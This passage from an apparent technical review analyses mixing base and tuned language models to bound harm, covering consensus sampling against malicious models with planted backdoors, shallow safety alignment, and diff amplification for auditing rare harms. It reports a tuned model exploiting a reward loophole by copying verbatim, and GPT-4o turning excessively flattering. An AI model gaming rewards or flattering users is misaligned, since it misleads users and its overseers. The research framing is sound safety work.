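A stricter way to combine two models gives each response the smaller of its two probabilities, then normalizes. Vyas and colleagues proposed this to limit copying of copyrighted text. They call a model k-near access-free if its distribution is within k bits of the distribution of a safe model, one trained without the work in question. If k limits the largest log-ratio between the two distributions, any event is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model.

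To obtain such a model, they split the training data in two, train one model on each half and combine them. If each work appears in only one half, at least one of the models is always safe for that work. For the combined model $p_{\min}$ and any set E of responses, they prove that

$$p_{\min}(E)\le\frac{\min\{b(E),a(E)\}}{1-\mathrm{TV}(b,a)},$$

written here for models b and a. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It is 0.49 in the A/B example, so the combined model writes x after A with probability 0.005/0.51 ≈ 0.0098, compared with 0.083 for the whole-response mixture.

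A program can sample from this distribution exactly by drawing complete responses y from b and accepting each with probability min(1, a(y)/b(y)) until one is accepted. This takes 1/(1 − TV) tries on average, or about two in the example. A result in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) implies that no distribution that always produces an answer has a smaller worst-case density ratio to the two models.

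The bound for the minimum also loosens as outputs get longer. The minimum never exceeds the geometric mean, so 1 − TV is at most $Z_\lambda$. In the 200-token example, 1 − TV is therefore at most 0.000035, and the bound is at least 0.00001/0.000035 ≈ 0.29, even though the tuned model's expected harm is only 0.00001.

Copyright is an easier case because a model that has never seen a work is so unlikely to copy it exactly. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a web dataset and combined them at each token. For the 350-million-parameter pair, k averaged 0.228 bits per token, while entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, averaged about 3.2 bits. If those averages held throughout a 200-token passage, the bound would allow the passage's probability to rise by a factor of 2⁴⁶, but from a starting point of about 2⁻⁶⁴⁵. For a harm that starts with probability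 0.00001, or about 2⁻¹⁷, a bound of 0.228 bits per token allows the probability to reach 1 after about 73 tokens.

The geometric mean of the two models at λ = 0.5 predicted text slightly better than the original models, with a cross-entropy loss of 3.13 against 3.2. The original models differed only in which half of the data they were trained on. A base model and its tuned version may disagree much more per token.

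A valid limit on one response doesn't limit what a determined user can get from many. The user can assemble a text from short answers that each stay within the limit. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition of near access-freeness gives no guarantee when a user sends many prompts.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

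The normalizer enters these bounds because the combined model always has to answer. Suppose instead that the program may give up. To sample from the whole-response mixture, it can draw y by random choice between the models and accept it with probability

$$\frac{b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda}}{(1-\lambda)\,b(y)+\lambda\,a(y)}.$$

Each try returns y with probability exactly $b(y)^{1-\lambda}a(y)^{\lambda}$. After at most R tries, the chance of having returned y is at most R times that, so counting an abstention as harmless gives

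$$\mathbb{E}[c]\le R\,C_b^{1-\lambda}\,C_a^{\lambda}.$$

The bound on expected harm no longer depends on the normalizer $Z_\lambda$, but the abstention rate does: it is $(1-Z_\lambda)^R$. With R = 10, the expected harm in the running example is at most 0.003, but the program answers only about 0.035% of the time. If a user repeats the prompt until the program answers, the bound is again divided by $Z_\lambda$.

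Kalai and colleagues use this design for any number of models, some of which may be malicious. Their algorithm has three parameters: the number of models k, the number s assumed safe, and the number of tries R.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute the response's probability under every model.
3. Accept with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.
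4. After R rejections, abstain.

The probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe" and doesn't require knowing which models are safe. The abstention rate depends on how much the safe models' output distributions overlap. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the smaller of their two probabilities for each response, summed over all responses, is at least 0.2. Then the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is about 12% for R = 20 tries.

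In a test of consensus sampling, three sources used the same image model, but one hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an unsafe image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no unsafe images, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one try to zero with four. The test was deliberately easy, because the malicious source gave its own image probability 1 and the ordinary sources gave that image almost zero probability.

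*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken consensus sampling, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes such models. The risk is at most R times that of the safest models however the others behave, so an attacker can only raise the risk up to that limit or make the algorithm abstain more often.

With a base model and its tuned version, setting s = 1 limits the risk to R times that of the safer model. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models. They also warn that overlap may shrink exponentially with response length, and suggest increasing it through measures such as using short, fixed-format answers and training models towards a common distribution.

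### Average and worst-case limits on divergence

λ can also change from token to token to keep the mixture within a chosen distance of the safer model. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this to reduce copying by large language models. Their safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, takes the place of a, and the large model takes the place of b. At each token they look for the distribution closest to b whose KL divergence from a is at most a budget $k_t$. The solution is the per-token mixture, with λ just large enough to meet the budget. The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so budgets that add up to K keep the total at or below K.

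Two additions adjust the budget to the risk. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, since the models often agree for long stretches. The program also subtracts an initial debt if the prompt contains tokens that b predicts far better than a, which suggests that b has memorized the source. Copying tended to start early in a response, and the debt keeps the first tokens close to the safe model. Removing either addition gave a worse trade-off.

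In the main token-level test, He and colleagues combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the large model's excess copying relative to the safe model, the best scores were 0.53 for factual precision and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone.

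The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, because a KL limit restrains rare harms poorly. Suppose harm has probability 0.00001 under a and probability h under the mixture. The divergence must then be at least

$$h\log\frac{h}{0.00001}+(1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{0.99999}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence reaches 1 at h ≈ 0.118, so a total budget of K = 1 for the whole response allows the probability of harm to rise from 1 in 100,000 to almost 12%. Always responding harmfully would require a divergence of only 11.5. He and colleagues tried per-token budgets from 0.1 to 20 over 200 tokens, so even their smallest total budget was 20, which is large enough to allow a harmful response every time.

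A limit of 1 on the largest log-ratio would instead keep harm below e × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00003. He et al. tested a version of their method with such a worst-case limit and found a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. Vyas et al. prove that if the log-ratio almost always stays close to its average, a KL limit gives nearly the same bound as a worst-case limit, plus a small term for the exceptions. For their geometric mean at λ = 0.5, they show that the KL divergence from the mixture to either model is at most 2 log(1/Z), so this guarantee also weakens with length.

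### Choosing the limit from data

All these methods leave someone to pick λ, R or K. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the user state an acceptable expected loss α and find the loosest limit that meets it. They start with a safe policy and an optimized one. With the tuned model as the safe policy and the base model as the less trusted one, the combined distribution is proportional to

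$$\min\{\,b(y),\;\beta\,a(y)\,\}.$$

At β = 1, this is the minimum distribution described above. A very small β gives the tuned model, and a very large β gives the base model.

To choose β, they use responses already collected from the safe policy. For each β, starting from the smallest, they reweight the observed losses by how much more or less likely each response would become. They then add a pessimistic term, as though one more response had the maximum loss B, and stop before the total exceeds α. They prove that the resulting expected loss is at most

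$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration observation were replaced. If α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.145.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy already meets α, that losses lie between 0 and B, and that new prompts resemble the old ones. It also assumes exact weights, which the practical version only approximates. The guarantee is an average over prompts and calibration samples, so it doesn't apply to the response to any particular prompt.

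In one experiment, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in a simulated design problem. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The limit kept this rate under control, and values of α above 0.6 even gave slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

A quantilizer needs a far smaller α. With q = 0.01, keeping the final expected cost to 0.01 requires a reference whose expected cost is at most 0.0001. If all calibration responses had equal weight, the pessimistic term alone would be B/(n + 1), so with B = 1 the method would need at least 9,999 responses, all harmless. Unequal weights would increase that number.

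The same procedure could in principle choose λ. Prinster and colleagues extend their theorem to other control parameters, provided that every response's log-probability changes smoothly with the parameter, which their clipping rule ensures. For the whole-response mixture, the log-probability changes with λ at a rate equal to the response's implicit reward minus the average. This rate can be very large for long responses, so a developer would have to limit the implicit reward before using the procedure.

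### Testing the mixture directly

The simplest way to bound a mixture's cost is to sample from it and count harmful responses. If the true rate of harm is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n harmless responses, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. One harmful response raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

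This bound does not depend on length, and computing it does not require Z or the models' probabilities. It applies to any sampling procedure, including per-token sampling and sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles, as long as the test uses the same procedure as deployment. Vyas and colleagues sampled 2,000 images from a protected image model and found no copies of the two pictures they had planted in the training data. That puts the copying rate below about 0.15%, whereas the theoretical guarantee allowed a rate up to 2⁵⁰¹ times the safe model's. Kalai and colleagues' image test supports only a weak claim because it used 30 prompts. Its 95% interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%, slightly above the 3/30 that this bound gives, because the interval is two-sided.

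Quantilizing then divides the limit by q:

| Harmless draws from the reference | Limit on the reference's rate of harm | Limit after quantilizing, q = 0.1 | Limit after quantilizing, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every harmful response. If an automated classifier catches only half of them, the limits double. The limits also apply only to the average over the test prompts. They don't cover a user who searches for prompts that cause harm, because those prompts come from a different distribution.

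Trying several values of λ and keeping the one with the fewest harmful draws makes the upper limit on harm too low. Prinster and colleagues describe the same bias in choosing among policies, where selection favours estimates that happen to understate the risk. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally among the candidates corrects for this. With ten values of λ, each gets 0.5%, and the limit when there are no harmful draws rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n. If each value is tested with 30,000 draws and the chosen mixture produces no harmful ones, the limit on its rate of harm is about 0.00018, or 0.018 after quantilizing with q = 0.01.

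## Measured harm as the mixing weight changes

Adding a tuned model's full behaviour delta to a base model can remove nearly all of the toxicity that a standard test detects. There is much less evidence about partial weights. Five papers from 2023 to 2025 report related work, but none of their main experiments measured harm at several values of λ between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Between them, the papers tested toxicity at full weight, tested truthfulness at several weights, blended two tuned models and gave some sample responses to individual prompts.

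### Toxicity at full weight

The largest measured drop comes from the proxy-tuning experiments of Liu, Han and colleagues, which added the delta of a 7B Llama 2 chat model to larger base models. The experiments used 2,800 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements about 14 demographic groups, with 200 prompts per group. Each prompt listed several statements about one group and asked the model to complete the list, so a good response declines to continue. A classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, judged whether each response was toxic.

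| Model | Toxic responses, 13B | Toxic responses, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Proxy-tuned, λ = 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Directly tuned | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The small chat model that supplied the delta also scored 0.0%. In this test, its safety training carried over almost completely to base models two and ten times its size, although its arithmetic training had not. The 0.1% figure is about three of 2,800 responses.

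These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 2 dates from 2023. The test also used greedy decoding, so it covered only one response per prompt. If a model opened with a refusal 60% of the time and a hateful statement 40% of the time, greedy decoding would always produce the refusal and the model would get a perfect score. A soft optimizer that samples from the same model would produce the hateful opening 40% of the time.

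Even if the responses had been random samples, finding no toxic ones among 2,800 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the toxic rate is below about 0.11%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a rate of 0.11% to 11%. Generation also stopped at the first line break, so the classifier did not score anything a model might have written after an opening line of refusal.

The toxicity rates at the two ends of the range do not determine the rates at intermediate weights. If toxicity fell linearly with λ, the 13B model would be toxic about 35% of the time at λ = 0.5. If every prompt instead involved the same single choice between a toxic and a harmless continuation, the log-odds would fall linearly, and the rate at λ = 0.5 would be about 5%. The rate could also exceed 70%, since harm can peak at an intermediate weight, as it did in the constructed example.

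### Truthfulness at several weights

Liu, Han and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many written to invite a common misconception. Two trained classifiers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Answers became steadily more truthful as λ rose, while informativeness peaked at λ = 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, and that more tuning makes it decline to answer more often.

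Refusals do not explain most of the gain up to λ = 1. With the full delta, the percentage of the 13B model's answers that were truthful rose from 56.9% to 90.5%, and the percentage that were informative rose from 90.7% to 91.4%. At 70B, truthfulness rose from 60.0% to 92.3% and informativeness fell by less than a point. Some of the improvement came from the system message that only the chat model received. Liu, Han and colleagues note that this message greatly improves the chat models' results on TruthfulQA.

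Zhu, Zhang and Wang found a similar trend with smaller changes in a newer sweep. They used their single-model version of logit mixing, which puts the preference training in one added layer.

| λ | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

Here λ = 0 is a supervised fine-tuned model rather than the raw base model, so the sweep covers only the last stage of tuning. The evaluation setup also differed from the one used for proxy-tuning, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to preference data that rewarded honesty.

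Truthfulness is a poor measure of harm. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are truthful, so a mixture could become both more truthful and more dangerous.

### Trading helpfulness against harmlessness

Mitchell and colleagues measured harm directly while varying w, which divides the mixture between their helpful and harmless versions of Llama-2-7B rather than between a pretrained and an instruction-tuned model. They trained the two versions on the corresponding parts of Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on prompts such as a question about how to steal a neighbour's guitars, where a helpful answer assists a theft.

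The evaluation used 256 single-turn prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each response would satisfy a critical user and, separately, the probability that it would harm the user or society. Changing w produced a smooth frontier between helpfulness and the fraction of harmful responses. Adding both deltas to the 70B base model instead of the 7B one improved the whole frontier, giving more helpfulness for the same amount of harm.

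This result shows that weights on logits can adjust harm gradually. However, the weights on the two deltas always summed to 1, so the mixture never moved towards the base model. Both endpoints had also learned to answer as a chatbot. A base model may instead continue a prompt as a forum thread or a list of further questions, so a mixture of a base model and a chatbot may change less smoothly.

The test was also too small to measure rare harms. If 10% of responses are harmful, 256 prompts give a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Even if no responses were harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate would be about 1.2%.

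The judge adds further uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human annotators whether 100 responses contained factual errors, and the two agreed 61% of the time. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. This is encouraging for fact-checking, but the comparison did not cover judgments of harm.

### Refusals and hallucinations in single examples

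Liu, Guo and colleagues give the clearest example of a refusal appearing as λ rises. They asked mixtures of two Zephyr-7b models how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the response listed steps. At λ = 1/6 it said that it did not condone criminal activity, but then gave a general overview. At λ = 1 it strongly advised against making one and warned of legal consequences. At λ = 10 it still advised against it, but the text was garbled.

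These examples show only one response to one prompt at each weight, so they illustrate the change but don't measure it. If a model complied with such a request 20% of the time, a single sample would show a refusal four times out of five. The model at λ = 0 was again a supervised fine-tuned model, not a raw base model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also changed the distribution by sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k and top-p sampling. These settings are normal for a chatbot, but they suppress the rare responses that a cost bound has to include.

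Their second example concerns hallucination, meaning content that the source text does not support. The task was to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a proposal as natural prose without adding anything. They trained a PaLM 2 model for this with a reward model that detected added content, then tried eight values of λ from 0.011 to 10. For a prompt about letting people discharge student loans in bankruptcy, the response at λ = 0.011 added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in the list. At λ = 2, the response kept to the arguments and still read as prose. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted meaningless fragments between them.

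Verbatim copying scores well under that reward because it adds no content. Extrapolation pushed the model towards exploiting this loophole, which is what a soft optimizer is meant to avoid. A reference distribution with λ well above 1 can therefore reflect strong optimization before soft optimization begins.

### How far extrapolation can go

The weight at which text breaks down varies between pairs of models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) mixed supervised fine-tuned models with preference-tuned ones at λ = 2 and compared the results with λ = 1. The scores below are win rates on two tests of open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

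| Model | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 1 | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, λ = 1 | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

Both larger models improved on both tests. The smallest model got worse on both, and Llama 3.2 3B had mixed results. The two smaller models have identical AlpacaEval 2 figures at λ = 2, including the unadjusted ones, so one of those entries may be a copying error. The Arena-Hard results alone show that λ = 2 can help one pair of models and harm another.

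Some pairs still perform well at much larger weights. In another experiment, Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate a mixture of itself and a version with further training in mathematics. With a target of λ = 10, it solved 81.6% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, up from 80.2% before this training, and its responses were 42% shorter. The best score was 85.2%, at λ = 1.5. Training lasted only 200 steps, so the model may have moved only part of the way to the λ = 10 target. If so, it would be more coherent than the mixture.

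A harm benchmark will not detect that a model has started producing garbled text, because such text is rarely toxic and gives no usable instructions. If a developer chose λ by harm score alone, a weight that ruined the model could look like the safest option. Harm scores at λ above 1 are informative only alongside a measure of whether the responses still make sense.

### Which tokens carry the safety change

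Proxy-tuning changed the base model's most likely token at a minority of positions, mostly near the start of the response. Of the four datasets that Liu, Han and colleagues checked, ToxiGen had the highest share of changed positions.

Judging by the affected words, much of the change seems to be in how the model frames its answer. On TruthfulQA, the tokens with the largest increases in probability often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In arithmetic, the chosen token's probability rose by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it states the result.

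Qi, Panda and colleagues studied the same pattern for safety in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that a tuned model and its base differ most over the first few tokens of a response to a harmful request. A base model usually goes on to refuse if its response begins with the opening words of a refusal. Starting a tuned model's response with compliant words makes it much more likely to comply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

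If alignment is this shallow, harm at an intermediate λ depends mostly on one early choice. Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 2% of the time and the tuned model 99% of the time, and that after the opening they behave identically. Mixing moves the log-odds of refusal in a straight line from −3.9 to 4.6, which gives these probabilities of a compliant opening:

| λ | Compliant opening |
|---|---|
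| 0 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 8% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.01% |

Most of the change happens between λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75. At λ = 0.5, the mixture complies 41 times as often as the tuned model. The curve also depends on the prompt. If the tuned model refuses another request only 60% of the time, the mixture at λ = 0.5 complies with it about 85% of the time. A weight that works on obviously harmful requests can therefore fail on ambiguous or disguised ones.

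In this simplified case, mixing token by token gives the same distribution as mixing whole responses, because the models disagree only at the opening and so every response has the same product of normalizers. Sequential Monte Carlo would therefore use more compute without changing the amount of harm. That method would help if the two models also disagreed later in harmful responses, as they do after A in the A/B example.

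The credit-card response at λ = 1/6 began with a disclaimer and then turned to the request with "However". Each new sentence adds to the risk of such a turn. Suppose that after a refusal the base model turns to helping with probability 5% per sentence, and the tuned model with probability 0.1%. Over ten sentences, the chance is 40% for the base model, 1% for the tuned model, and about 7% for the mixture at λ = 0.5 and 24% at λ = 1/6. A test that checks only for refusal phrases, or only the first line, would count all of these responses as safe.

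Shallow alignment does allow a first check that takes little compute. One pass of each model over a harmful prompt gives both sets of logits for the first token, and a program can combine them at any number of weights without generating text. This shows roughly the weight at which refusals become dominant for each prompt. The developer can then draw most samples near those weights and judge the complete responses.

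Sparse changes can have causes other than safety tuning. Mitchell and colleagues found that only a few tokens changed much when they added a large base model to a small tuned one. That comparison shows where model size matters, but it gives little evidence about where safety tuning matters.

### Amplifying the delta to find rare harms

Tuning can introduce harms as well as remove them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues cite April 2025, when OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o became excessively flattering towards users. Mixing weakens such a change when λ is below 1 and strengthens it when λ is above 1. If the tuning was harmful, raising λ makes the mixture more harmful, so the mixture's safety depends on the choice of models.

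The same effect can help auditors find unwanted behaviors caused by training that ordinary sampling would almost never show. Aranguri and McGrath proposed this use in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). They subtract the logits before training from the logits after training, then add a positive multiple of the difference to the logits after training, which gives a mixture with λ above 1.

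Suppose tuning raised the probability of a harmful response from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. An auditor would need about a million draws from the tuned model to see it once. At λ = 2, the response's score before normalization is (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³, so if the product of the normalizers is about 1, the auditor needs only about a thousand draws. That product may be much larger if the models disagree on many other things. If it is 50, the response's probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the auditor needs about 50,000 draws.

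Harmful responses are more frequent in amplified samples than in the tuned model's own output, but the auditor can correct for this. For the per-token mixture, the auditor can compute a(y) and $p_2(y)$ for each sampled response. Adding up the weights a(y)/$p_2(y)$ of the harmful samples and dividing by the total number of draws gives an unbiased estimate of the tuned model's own rate. The estimate can still be unreliable, because harmful responses that are rare at λ = 2 but common under the tuned model would have very large weights.

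Amplification is much worse at finding harms that tuning reduced but did not eliminate. If a harmful response has probability 10⁻³ under the base model and 10⁻⁶ under the tuned one, its score at λ = 2 is only 10⁻⁹. The response becomes more likely as λ falls towards 0. An audit of a reference distribution with λ between 0 and 1 therefore also needs samples taken with λ closer to 0, where harms from pretraining are more common.

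## Measured coverage as the mixing weight changes

Moving λ towards 0 should restore some of the base model's range, along with its harms. How much it restores depends on how range is measured. Most tests that combine a base model with its tuned version measure how varied the responses are, and one showed a modest gain at λ = 0.5 with no visible loss of quality. A quantilizer more specifically needs enough probability on responses that succeed.

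### Variety, accuracy and success within k attempts

Measures of variety score how much responses to the same prompt differ, so ten different wrong answers score well. Accuracy is the chance that a single response is correct, averaged over tasks, so it can hide tasks that a model never solves. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both are 50% accurate, but with ten attempts per task the first still solves 50% and the second solves 99.9%. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, captures this difference.

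Pass@k also comes nearest to the coverage a quantilizer needs. Let s be the probability that one response from the reference solves a given task, so that pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$. If the score ranks solutions at the top, a quantilizer with q = 1/k succeeds with probability ks, or with certainty once ks reaches 1. The two quantities are always close:

$$\text{pass@}k \;\le\; \min(1, ks) \;\le\; \frac{\text{pass@}k}{1-1/e} \approx 1.58\,\text{pass@}k.$$

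The first inequality holds because the chance of at least one success in k attempts cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances. The second holds because pass@k is at least $1-e^{-ks}$, which is at least $(1-1/e)\min(1,ks)$. Both still hold after averaging over tasks. If a mixture's pass@100 is 40%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a perfect scoring function would succeed on 40% to 63% of tasks. A less accurate scoring function would lower that figure, since pass@k counts a success whether or not the function can identify it.

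A developer can estimate pass@k for many values of k from one batch of n responses. If c of them succeed, the estimate is the share of all k-response subsets that contain at least one success. With two successes in 200 responses, the estimate of pass@100 is 75%.

### Why mixing logits favours agreement

If a good response has probability 0.01 under the base model but only 10⁻⁸ under the tuned one, the geometric mean of the two probabilities, at λ = 0.5, is 10⁻⁵. The whole-response mixture then makes it a thousandth as likely as a response to which both models give probability 0.01.

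Chan and colleagues place the geometric mean and the ordinary average in one family, the generalized means. With weight λ on the tuned model, the score of a response is

$$\big[(1-\lambda)\,b(y)^{\tau} + \lambda\,a(y)^{\tau}\big]^{1/\tau},$$

and dividing by the sum over all responses gives a probability. The power τ sets how the combination handles disagreement. The table applies equal weights to the response above.

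| τ | Type of mean | Score before normalization |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 10⁻⁸ |
| −1 | Harmonic | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | Geometric (logit mixing) | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | Ordinary average | 0.005 |
| 2 | Quadratic | 0.007 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.01 |

When τ is zero or negative, a response has nonzero probability only if both models give it nonzero probability, but when τ is positive, one model is enough. With equal weights, the ordinary average, quadratic mean and maximum all give this response a probability of at least 0.005 after normalization. They preserve harmful responses in the same way, so picking a model at random keeps a fixed share of the base model's harm.

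Chan and colleagues compared four of these means on five tasks. They combined one instruction-tuned model under two prompts, with equal weights and ten particles in the sequential Monte Carlo sampler. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task and model | Better single prompt | Minimum | Geometric | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
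| Database queries, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| School maths, Phi-4 | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The geometric mean beat the ordinary average in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model, and tied in the other. It did not always beat the better of the two prompts. Its gains came mainly on problems where both prompts had moderate success, with little gain where one prompt succeeded and the other failed. The second kind of problem matters most for restoring coverage, because the purpose of adding the base model is to recover solutions that the tuned model almost never produces.

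Chan and colleagues also prove that the average of two models has an accuracy exactly equal to the weighted average of theirs, so it cannot beat the more accurate one. The measured values differ from this prediction, presumably because ten particles only approximate the target. For Phi-4 on school maths, the two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, so the average should have scored about 10%, but it scored 3.9%.

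This limit applies to accuracy, not pass@k. If one model always solves half the tasks and the other always solves the rest, picking a model at random for each response gives only 50% accuracy but solves 99.9% of tasks within ten attempts. Comparing accuracy can therefore make the geometric mean look better on tasks where the ordinary average has better coverage. Chan and colleagues' results also come only from instruction-tuned models, which probably overlap more than a base model and its tuned version do.

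### How much knowledge a mixture keeps

A model keeps most of the knowledge it gained from pretraining when its logits are combined with those of a tuned model. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by adding a small model's behaviour delta to a large base model. They used three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) and two sets of 256 prompts, one of everyday requests and the other of factual questions. With GPT-4 judging factuality, the combination achieved on average nearly 70% of the factuality gain from replacing the small tuned model with the large one. The reverse combination, a large model's delta added to a small base model, mostly improved helpfulness.

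As in the Yo-Yo Ma example, the small models did not need to contain the facts. However, the gain came from a larger base model at full weight, so it does not show that lowering λ between two models of the same size recovers any knowledge.

Liu, Han and colleagues found similar gains with proxy-tuning. The table gives percentages of correct or truthful answers. For the trivia questions, they trained the small model on that task instead of using a chat model.

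| Model | Trivia, 13B | Trivia, 70B | TruthfulQA, multiple choice, 13B | TruthfulQA, multiple choice, 70B | TruthfulQA, written answers, 13B | TruthfulQA, written answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.8 | 45.2 | 38.6 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 60.0 |
| Proxy-tuned | 55.9 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Directly tuned | 59.5 | 63.1 | 61.6 | 68.3 | 87.3 | 85.8 |

On trivia, the proxy-tuned 70B model closed 98% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one. The small tuned model scored 55.8% by itself. Combining it with the 13B base model added only 0.1 points, while combining it with the 70B base model added 6.9, evidently because the combination used the larger model's knowledge.

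Proxy-tuned models gave more truthful written answers than directly tuned ones, by 3.2 points at 13B and 6.5 at 70B. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage knowledge that steering at decoding time preserves. But the directly tuned models did better on multiple-choice questions, by 4.2 points at 13B and 9.1 at 70B, which counts against this explanation. The proxy-tuned models' written answers were also slightly less informative, so caution may account for a little of the gain in truthfulness.

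Accuracy with one answer per question is a poor guide to how well a soft optimizer would do with many. If a proxy-tuned model gets a trivia question wrong, the correct answer could have a probability of 0.3 or 10⁻⁹. Best-of-100 would almost certainly find the correct answer at 0.3 but miss it at 10⁻⁹.

### Success within ten attempts

Liu, Han and colleagues measured pass@10 on code. Their tuned model was Llama 2 7B, trained further on code, especially Python, so it was not instruction-tuned. The results on DS-1000, a set of practical Python problems, were as follows:

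| Model | Pass@10, 13B | Pass@10, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.2% | 43.9% |
| Proxy-tuned | 42.8% | 50.6% |
| Directly tuned | 56.9% | 67.6% |

The small code model alone reached 53.6%, higher than either proxy-tuned model. On the other set of Python problems, where each solution is a single function, the proxy-tuned 70B model reached 70.7%, about two points above the small model. Adding a larger base model lowered pass@10 in three of four comparisons. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized.

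Here the tuned models had better coverage than the base models, whereas in the WebShop result from Oh, Zeng and colleagues, the base model solved far more tasks in 128 attempts. Further training can make solutions more likely by teaching a skill, or less likely by narrowing the model's behaviour, so no single λ is likely to give the best coverage on all tasks.

A mixture can also have better coverage than both of its models. Suppose a solution needs an unusual idea, followed by a correct format. The base model produces the idea with probability 0.2 and the correct format with probability 0.1. The tuned model produces the correct format with probability 0.95. The table shows the results of mixing at each step with λ = 0.5, for two values of the tuned model's probability of producing the idea.

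| Tuned model's chance of the idea | Pass@100, base | Pass@100, tuned | Pass@100, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 87% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 87% | 9% | 60% |

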